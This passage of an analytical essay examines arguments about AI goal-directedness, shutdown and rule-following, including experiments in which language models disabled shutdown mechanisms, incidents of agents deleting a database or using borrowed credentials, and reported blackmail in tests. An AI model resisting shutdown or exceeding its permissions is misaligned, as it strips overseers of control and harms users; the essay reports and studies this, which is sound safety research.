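Both kinds of rebuttal can turn up in one conversation. In the 2011 thread *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, the first commenter to answer imagined a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible but has a built-in rule against making more than 10,000 a day. It could delete the rule or build other paperclip machines without it. It could also make giant paperclips that later break up into millions of small ones, or spin the Earth so fast that a day lasts a fraction of a second. The commenter concluded that, since nobody can foresee every such trick,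 people should build a machine that doesn't want to break its rules.

Someone else asked why a machine would follow an instruction to maximize a number but not an instruction to stop. The answer was a comparison of two businessmen in a country that taxes everyone's earnings at 50%. One wants only money, so he obeys the letter of the tax law but moves his earnings to a foreign shelter. The other is glad to pay because the taxes help his country, so he never looks for a shelter. Another participant then asked why designers couldn't simply make the rules part of what the machine wants.

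At that point the objection shifted from a machine that resists its rules to people who can't write them all down. A machine that truly wants not to murder anybody might still freeze people alive so that they can't interfere with paperclip production. That isn't murder, and nobody had thought to forbid it. The commenter blamed the people who wrote "don't murder" when they meant "don't do anything bad", and doubted that even ten thousand rules would cover every case. Ancient Romans writing such a list would have left out a ban on slavery.

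### Outside the goals and within them

Muehlhauser and Helm make the same two objections in consecutive paragraphs. If designers add rules "outside of" a powerful machine's goals, the machine will treat them as obstacles. If they put the rules "within" its goals, they have to define words like "harm". We can apply the substitution test to each objection by replacing the machine with the rule-following clerk.

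| Step in the objection | With the clerk instead |
|---|---|
| The machine treats a rule outside its goals as an obstacle | Fails, because the clerk has no goal for the rule to obstruct |
| It deletes the rule, or builds a machine without it | Fails, because the clerk has no reason to |
| People would have to out-think it to stop this | Fails, because the clerk isn't trying to beat anyone |
| "Harm" and "humans" are ambiguous | Holds |
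| Defining harm as pain leads to the kind of disaster that maximizing pleasure would | Holds only in part |

The last step combines a faulty definition with a maximizer. A machine that minimizes suffering might painlessly kill everybody, since nobody would then be left to suffer. The clerk, who only applies a rule, wouldn't do that, but he would let a painless poison through if his rule forbade only pain. The definition is wrong in both cases, but only the maximizer searches for the worst consequence of the mistake.

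Muehlhauser and Helm explicitly assumed a future machine with a utility function that assigns values to states of the world. Even for such a machine, the claim about obstacles holds only if the rule is separate from the score. One commenter in the 2011 thread pointed out that designers could make a maximizer treat any plan with a suspiciously high score as unreliable and consult a person before acting on it.

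The agent that settles for "good enough" is a more interesting substitute than the clerk because, unlike the clerk, it has a goal. In the parcel example, the van scored 8, the careful motorbike 9, and the motorbike that ignores red lights 9.5. Suppose somebody adds a rule against running red lights. With a threshold of 7, the agent can use the van and meet its goal within the rule. With a threshold of 9.2, only the motorbike that ignores red lights is good enough, so the agent can't meet its goal without breaking the rule. Whether it breaks the rule then depends on whether it gives more weight to the rule or the goal. A machine can therefore treat a rule as an obstacle without maximizing anything, but only if it has a goal that it can't adequately reach while keeping the rule. A maximizer is in that position much more often, because almost any rule lowers the best score it can get.

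A commenter in the thread also worried that a machine designing its own replacement would have no reason to copy over a safeguard it doesn't care about. This worry doesn't depend on a maximizer, since a clerk drafting the next edition of a rulebook can leave out a page by accident.

### "Just switch it off"

The usual reply to "why not just turn it off?" is that the machine will resist, because it can't finish its job once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

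Suppose a machine delivers parcels until evening, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will switch it off at noon. It delivers 5 parcels by noon or 10 by evening. Blocking the switch takes enough time to cost it one parcel, but lowers the chance of a noon shutdown to 10%. Its expected number of parcels is

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 if it leaves the switch alone, and

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5 if it blocks the switch.

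A machine that maximizes parcels blocks the switch because it compares the short day with the long one on a single scale and always chooses the higher total. It doesn't need to fear death to do this. The clerk has a rule to stop when told, so he stops. The "good enough" agent leaves the switch alone if 7.5 parcels will do, but may block it if it needs 8. An imitator resists if the people or characters it imitates would resist in its position.

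Some maximizers would accept being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that wants whatever its owner wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and lets her switch it off whenever the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so it has a reason to keep the switch working. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain what she wants, and it weakens if she often presses the switch by mistake.

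In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley denied that agents with gaps in their preferences must lose out, and in later work on what he calls the shutdown problem he proposed deliberately building such gaps into machines. Suppose a machine has a gap between a short day, with 5 parcels delivered by noon, and a long day, with 10 delivered by evening, like the gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. It prefers neither day, and the prospect of an eleventh parcel doesn't make it prefer the long one. If it were exactly indifferent instead, the eleventh parcel would make the long day better and give the machine a reason to secure it.

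Thornley's machine prefers more parcels to fewer when it compares days of the same length, and has no preference between days of different lengths. He proved that, under some further conditions, such a machine chooses as if it could not affect how long it will run. In the parcel example, blocking the switch would mean delivering 4 parcels instead of 5 on the short day, and 9 instead of 10 on the long one, so the machine leaves the switch alone. The argument requires only that resistance always cost at least a little time or energy, and Thornley expects that it will.

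Thornley and four colleagues also tried to train this kind of preference into simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. The agents' reward shrank if they kept choosing runs of the same length. They learned to collect coins efficiently whatever the length of the run, and chose between short and long runs more or less at random. A grid world is much simpler than a warehouse, though, and an agent that doesn't resist shutdown can still do damage before anyone shuts it down. Wentworth and David Lorell have also argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences may find it worthwhile to commit itself in ways that fill them, and so could end up with the single scale of preference that Thornley wanted to avoid.

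His proposal shows that the shutdown rebuttal assumes a machine that ranks being on against being off, not just one that maximizes. For any given length of day, his machine maximizes the number of parcels as fully as the original did, but it leaves the switch alone because it has no such ranking.

### "Just give it a modest goal"

If an AI is dangerous because it wants as much of something as possible, its designers could give it a limited goal instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips might never stop, because it could always become a little more certain that it had.

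Suppose it has made the paperclips and puts the chance of a miscount at 1%. It scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each recount halves the remaining doubt. After *n* recounts its expected score is

1 − 0.01/2ⁿ.

This rises with every recount and never reaches 1. A machine that maximizes it will keep counting as long as it can, and will take over more equipment if that helps it count better. Suppose each recount also subtracts 0.0001 from what the machine is maximizing. The sixth recount reduces the doubt by 0.01/2⁶, or about 0.00016, which is more than the amount subtracted. The seventh would reduce it by only about 0.00008, so the machine stops after six.

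Somebody in the 2011 thread proposed essentially this, arguing that a machine told to calculate digits of pi within a fixed amount of time and energy would have no reason to exceed the limit. Another participant replied that the machine would use everything it could get to verify how close it was to the limit, so its makers would need "an infinite tower of limits". That reply is too pessimistic if the penalty covers everything the machine uses, including what it uses for checking. But somebody has to measure all of this, which is hard if the machine can persuade other people or machines to do the counting.

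Only a maximizer would treat being slightly more certain as reason enough to recount. An agent content with a 98% chance of success would stop before the first recount. Muehlhauser and Helm, summarizing research on how primates choose, report that in some situations the brain also settles for good enough, going ahead with the first action whose expected value reaches a threshold.

The remaining worry is that nothing makes the agent prefer a mild way of reaching its threshold to a drastic one. Bostrom pointed out that an easy way to get a modest job done might be to build a maximizer and have it do the job.

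Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed an agent called a quantilizer that limits this risk. It weights the actions a person might plausibly take by how likely each one is, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the best 1% of that distribution. This makes any action at most 100 times likelier than it was for the person, so if a person would do something disastrous one time in a million, the quantilizer will do it at most one time in 10,000. The guarantee gets weaker with use, because a thousand such choices could carry a total risk of up to about 10%. It also doesn't protect against disasters that people already cause fairly often.

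### "Just make it a tool"

In 2012 Karnofsky suggested building AI to work like a mapping program, which finds and displays the best route but leaves the driving to a person. The usual reply is that tools turn into agents.

In one version of this reply, the pressure comes from the program itself. A program whose goal is to make its answers as accurate as possible has a reason to acquire more computers or make the world easier to predict. This happens only if the program chooses actions for their effects on the world, and a program can maximize without doing that. A chess program searches millions of positions for the best move, but it considers only legal moves, so it never considers actions outside the game, such as unplugging its opponent. This version therefore assumes something narrower than maximizing, and a mapping program doesn't obviously satisfy that assumption.

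In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Branwen argued that the pressure to build agents comes from people who want things done. A system that has to wait for someone to approve each step is slower and more expensive than one that acts for itself. He also argued that systems learn better if they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Despite the title, his argument doesn't require the machine to want anything. In the same way, an office in a hurry will let a clerk issue permits without sending each one to a supervisor, because he gets through more of them.

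This version passes the substitution test, and events have confirmed it. Language models that once only wrote text are now agents that edit code and run programs. But "agent" here means a system that acts without waiting for permission, and such a system may still follow its instructions as the clerk does. People who conclude that it will gather resources or fight its operators need another argument, and they usually use the one about maximizers.

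### What the defenders reply

People who use these rebuttals can give up the theorems and appeal to selection pressure instead. Yudkowsky wrote in reply to Shah that almost any training process that grades later outcomes will penalize a strategy that goes round in circles. He thinks evolution did the same to animals, and that this is why they mostly behave as though they rank their desires.

Another commenter on Shah's essay, replying to Yudkowsky, split the argument into two claims. The first is that the machine cares about outcomes, and the second is that a very competent machine of this kind will do the frightening things, such as gathering resources. The commenter thought training could well make the first claim true, particularly when developers reward success on long tasks. But he said the argument depends on AI caring almost only about outcomes, and complained that people treat this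 assumption as a detail.

His example was a classroom stock market with pupils who don't care how much play money they finish with. They want the prices to show funny numbers, such as 666. Anyone who cared about the money could easily exploit them, but they are still getting what they want. Another participant answered that these pupils would soon run out of money, and that those who traded sensibly would then set the prices.

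That answer works for markets, where money buys influence over prices. Something similar could happen to machines, because developers also select AI systems by results, but they select for other things too. A coding agent that fixes every bug and also reads its user's private e-mail will lose customers if they find out. Selection therefore favours systems that get results without visible misbehaviour, and the outcome depends on how much misbehaviour people can see. Like Grace, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) finds some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour but doesn't treat the result as inevitable.

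*Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that two popular stories about how AI might seize control both require a machine that plans by consequences, and questions whether we should take such a machine for granted. In one story, a machine behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. In the other, it takes over whatever determines its reward. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that if a machine pursued some long-term goal with enormous power, its makers would need to get that goal almost exactly right. But he argues that nobody needs to build such a machine, especially at the intermediate levels of ability where he thinks AI could help most with safety research.

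Some critics question whether having a goal leads to a struggle for power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which often seek power without trying to wipe out every rival, partly because they may place at least modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. They also cite the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who asked what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep more options open, but he found no general tendency to gather resources. Cappelen and colleagues regard the matter as unsettled. Gallow's result is also about random desires, whereas developers train machines to finish jobs, many of which go better with more resources.

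### Models that resist shutdown or overstep

Since 2025, people have observed some of this behaviour instead of deducing it. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen language models a series of easy problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Across more than 100,000 trials, some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to interfere, while others hardly ever did.

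Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an early version of the experiment and suspected that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they specified that allowing the shutdown did, the models they tested stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues found that clearer wording reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it in every model.

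The details don't fit a maximizer well. A machine that only maximized the number of problems it finished would ignore the request to allow shutdown wherever it appeared, but these models were less likely to obey the request in the standing instructions at the start than in the user's message. A habit learned in training is a more likely explanation. Developers reward models for completing tasks, often in settings where something has gone wrong and the model has to find a way around it. A model trained like that may treat a shutdown warning as another fault to fix, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right. The model may also be imitating stories in which machines refuse to be switched off.

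Outside the laboratory, the more common problem has been agents that go beyond what anyone authorized. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted an investor's live database, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes a model that lacked the login it needed for a routine task. The model found and used someone else's credential instead of asking the user for the login. Developers have reported more serious cases since.

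The agent that used the borrowed credential behaved very much as the first commenter in 2011 predicted, but it didn't need to be maximizing anything. It had a job that it couldn't finish within its permissions, like the courier who could meet the threshold only by running the red light. The evidence therefore revives the rebuttal about rules as obstacles more than any other. It also revives the shutdown rebuttal, but as a claim about how often particular models resist under particular instructions. It doesn't support the reply about modest goals, because these models overstepped to get a job done, not to become more certain that a finished job was done.

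The new basis also changes which models we should expect to resist and how much we should expect training to help. If resistance followed from competence, the most capable models should resist most reliably, and training that left their competence intact shouldn't help much. But in the Palisade experiment, leading models from different companies behaved very differently. Anthropic also nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4's blackmail and sabotage in its own tests by training the model on advice about other people's dilemmas. Developers can evidently change the behaviour, whatever its cause, at least in the situations they know how to test.

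## Without a maximizer, do these failures amount to danger?

An objection can hold without assuming a maximizer and still show only that a machine will sometimes make mistakes, as people and ordinary software do. People who agree that all four proposals fail can still disagree about whether to expect a catastrophe or frequent minor problems.

### The genie's two properties

Muehlhauser and Helm combine mistakes with power in a thought experiment. An unstoppably powerful genie announces that it will return in fifty years for a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce with great precision throughout the universe. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. Nobody can change the principles afterwards. Muehlhauser and Helm call this a Golem Genie, after a creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories follows instructions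 exactly, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

They expect a disaster because the genie has two properties: literalness, which means it recognizes only precise rules and ignores what people would call common sense, and superpower, which means it can reshape reality with unexpectedly efficient methods. If its principle is to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible.

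John Danaher, in a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, turned the story into an argument with separate premises about power and values. The first is that a superintelligent AI would probably be vastly more powerful than people, and the second is that its values would probably contradict theirs. If both are true, he thinks "doom" is likely to follow. But he notes that the premise about power is controversial, because some people think developers could confine such an AI.

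The objections to rules, upbringing, examples and checking support something like the assumption about values. Language models are much less literal than the genie, but a model that has learned the wrong rule from its examples still does something other than what people meant. None of these objections shows that the machine will be powerful. In the older argument, much of the power came from maximization.

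But the genie would be dangerous even if it maximized nothing. Suppose its principle is that people must keep their promises. Muehlhauser and Helm mention that, under some moral theories, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch ought not to stop and save the victim of a car crash. If the genie enforced that rule, crash victims everywhere would keep dying for lack of help. A clerk who lived by the same rule might leave one person to die before someone corrected him. The genie does more harm because its rule applies everywhere and nobody can revise it. People could give a machine's rules much the same reach and permanence by building the machine into their institutions, even if it wanted nothing.

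### The case for ordinary mistakes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't expect people to give a machine that much control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them, each of which happens at its own pace. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, and they expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI in the meantime.

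A slow pace gives people time to find mistakes. Organizations rarely give a new system their most dangerous job first, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a machine that took commands too literally would fail at the smaller jobs that come before it. If it bought paperclips in an absurd way, somebody would notice the mistake long before it ran a steelworks. They also recommend safeguards from other kinds of engineering, such as giving a system only the access it needs and stopping it automatically when something passes a set limit. These safeguards don't require the machine to have good values.

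Companies also have reasons to fix mistakes they have to pay for. A summary of the essay, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), contrasts aviation and self-driving cars, where liability for accidents is clear, with social media. If a car hits someone, there is a victim, a date and a company to sue, but it is hard to prove that an app made a million teenagers slightly more anxious. The argument that companies will fix their mistakes is therefore strongest where accidents are visible and somebody has to pay for them.

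Insurance can cover many of the mistakes that remain. If each of 1,000 clinics independently has a 1% chance per year of making a $1 million mistake, an average of ten will make one each year, and the chance that more than twenty do is below 0.2%. An insurer with $20 million available can therefore pay all the claims in nearly every year. People already accept fallible doctors and drivers on roughly these terms.

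### Copied, unnoticed or permanent

The insurance calculation changes if all the clinics use the same model. Suppose there is again a 1% chance per year of a costly mistake, but now every clinic makes it at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but it comes as a single loss of $1 billion about once a century, which is fifty times what the insurer has available.

Ordinary software, which has no goal, already fails like this. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but many of the computers had to be repaired by hand. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the failure was obvious and people could undo most of the damage. It also shows that one small mistake can stop millions of machines before anyone can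 react.

Ordinary bugs in the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software did serious harm because people trusted it. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because Horizon showed that money was missing. Many of them had reported that the figures were wrong, but the Post Office, which was responsible for correcting the errors, insisted for years that the system was reliable. Some of those convicted went to prison, and some died before their names were cleared.

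AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly because people will be cautious, and that controlling AI is enough without giving it good values. It also objects to setting aside some risks as "speculative", a word Narayanan and Kapoor apply above all to catastrophic misalignment. The example of the software company that set out to double its output partly supports the critics on caution, because people there cut back on code review before anyone could know the long-term effects. But there is no sign of worse code so far, so they may have stopped doing only reviews the company didn't need.

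Correction also costs money. In their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for making society more resilient instead of restricting what companies can release, but they acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. Their argument shows that people could keep most AI failures small, but it gives less reason to think that they will. The argument is weakest for irreversible failures, because improving the system afterwards doesn't help the people it has already harmed.

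### Random cases and selected ones

Another argument that these failures aren't dangerous is that edge cases are rare by definition. On this view, they matter only because a maximizer would seek them out, and a machine that handles cases as they arise will seldom meet one. A worked example shows how much of this is true.

Suppose a city scores building plans for fire safety. The correct scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, but the scoring rule mistakenly counts exits that lead into a locked courtyard. One plan in 100 has such exits and gets 30 points too many, and these plans are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. If a clerk picks plans at random, 1% of them will have an inflated score.

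Now suppose he approves only plans that score above some threshold *t*. Let *N*(*z*) be the share of a bell curve that lies more than *z* standard deviations above its average. The share of approved plans with a false score is

0.01 × *N*((*t* − 80)/10) / [0.01 × *N*((*t* − 80)/10) + 0.99 × *N*((*t* − 50)/10)].

The table shows the results for 10,000 plans.

| Plans selected | Correctly scored | Falsely scored | Share falsely scored |
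|---|---|---|---|
| All, or a random sample | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| Score above 60 | 1,571 | 98 | 6% |
| Score above 70 | 225 | 84 | 27% |
| Score above 80 | 13 | 50 | 79% |
| Score above 90 | 0.3 | 16 | 98% |

The same rule applies in every row, and it is wrong about one plan in 100 overall but nearly all the plans with the highest scores. The clerk isn't searching for anything, and nobody has to know about the courtyard. An architect who redraws her plans until they score high will tend to produce plans like those in the bottom rows, even if she believes she is making the building safer.

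Selecting for high scores magnifies errors that make a plan look better than it is, but not errors that make it look worse. If the flaw took away 30 points, hardly any of the affected plans would score above 70, and the city would wrongly reject some safe buildings. When a flaw raises scores, the affected plans are concentrated near the top, which can also help the city find it. An inspector who visited the 16 or so buildings with scores above 90 would soon notice the courtyards, whereas one who visited 16 buildings at random would probably see none.

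People and training processes can do the selecting even if the AI model doesn't. Developers try many versions of a model and release one that scores well. Training strengthens whatever gets a high score, including errors that pass checks. Users also select by trying repeatedly until something works. If a model complies with a forbidden request 1% of the time, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and can then post the successful wording online for others.

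Rare errors can also add up if a model makes enough decisions, even if nothing selects for them. Edge cases can therefore be dangerous without an optimizer, though an optimizer would find the worst ones much faster.

### Will capable machines fail consistently?

The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) accepts that pursuing even a slightly wrong goal hard enough can lead to disaster, but doubts that more intelligent machines will pursue goals so single-mindedly. Humans are the most intelligent animals, and they constantly change their minds and undermine their own plans. His "hot mess" theory is that the more intelligent something is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be.

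He tested the idea with 14 volunteers, who all had a PhD or were working towards one. Some of them drew up a list of 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models. Five raters then ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, all without knowing his hypothesis. Within each of the three groups (living creatures, organizations and AI models), those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

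The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that a clever creature's behaviour may look incoherent because people don't understand its plans. A less coherent machine might still be more effective. In an invented example, a machine that has 100 units of ability and uses 50% of them coherently applies 50 units to its goal, while one that has 1,000 units and uses only 20% coherently applies 200. This seriously weakens any reassurance the survey offers. Jakub argues in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that asking how much influence a system has on the world is more useful than asking how coherent it is.

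Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements of how models fail. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes average out.

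For programming tasks, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. We can work out what the measure means for a single test that a model passes in a share *p* of its attempts. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0,

error = 1 − *p*, bias² = (1 − *p*)², variance = *p*(1 − *p*).

For one test, error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals the pass rate, *p*. A model that improves from passing 10% of the time to passing 90% becomes nine times as "incoherent", although most people would say it had become more dependable.

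The study's most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises as models reason for longer or take more actions. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. A rising pass rate can't generally explain this, because the models usually made more errors on the longer tasks. In larger Qwen3 models, errors were less erratic on easy questions but slightly more erratic on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

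In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right target before learning to pursue it reliably. In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, they suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

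*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, disputes this conclusion. He points out that, by the paper's measure, a model that is almost never wrong can count as extremely incoherent if its few errors vary, and a rock counts as perfectly coherent. He also argues that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, so it doesn't indicate whether a capable machine would have the wrong goal, and that a machine hiding its aims could behave well whenever researchers measured it. A co-author of the paper replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name for what they measured, and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence.

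The finding about longer reasoning has also drawn criticism. Hägele and colleagues compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question and found the longer ones more erratic but about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one can. If so, the result may depend on the questions rather than on any tendency of the models. A commenter on RobertM's post defended the study as weak evidence, because a highly capable machine with a fixed wrong goal should fail the same way each time. That seems fair, at least for models from 2025 on tasks with known answers.

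The distinction between bias and variance also helps us judge how bad a failure could become. Erratic errors (variance) in 1,000 clinics will mostly happen at different times, so an insurer can cover them, but consistent errors (bias) can happen in every clinic at once. Using models from several developers may not help much. Hägele and colleagues cite research showing that larger models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them.

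Averaging several attempts reduces only the erratic part of the error, the variance, and leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose a model's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3, for a total error of 0.4. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and the total to 0.13, but no number of answers will bring the total below 0.1. A model also can't average several attempts at an action that can't be undone.

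The surviving objections mostly predict consistent errors. If developers train a model on a flawed rule, or reward it for answers that only look good, it will get better at following that rule or producing those answers. Hägele and colleagues saw little of this because they chose tasks with clear right answers. They worry that when the training target is wrong, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models become more capable and their other errors shrink.

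Sohl-Dickstein took some comfort in thinking that people would notice incoherence at every stage of development. That is plausible for erratic errors, because running the model twice may give two different answers. But if the error is consistent, the model gives the same answer both times, which a checker may take as confirmation.
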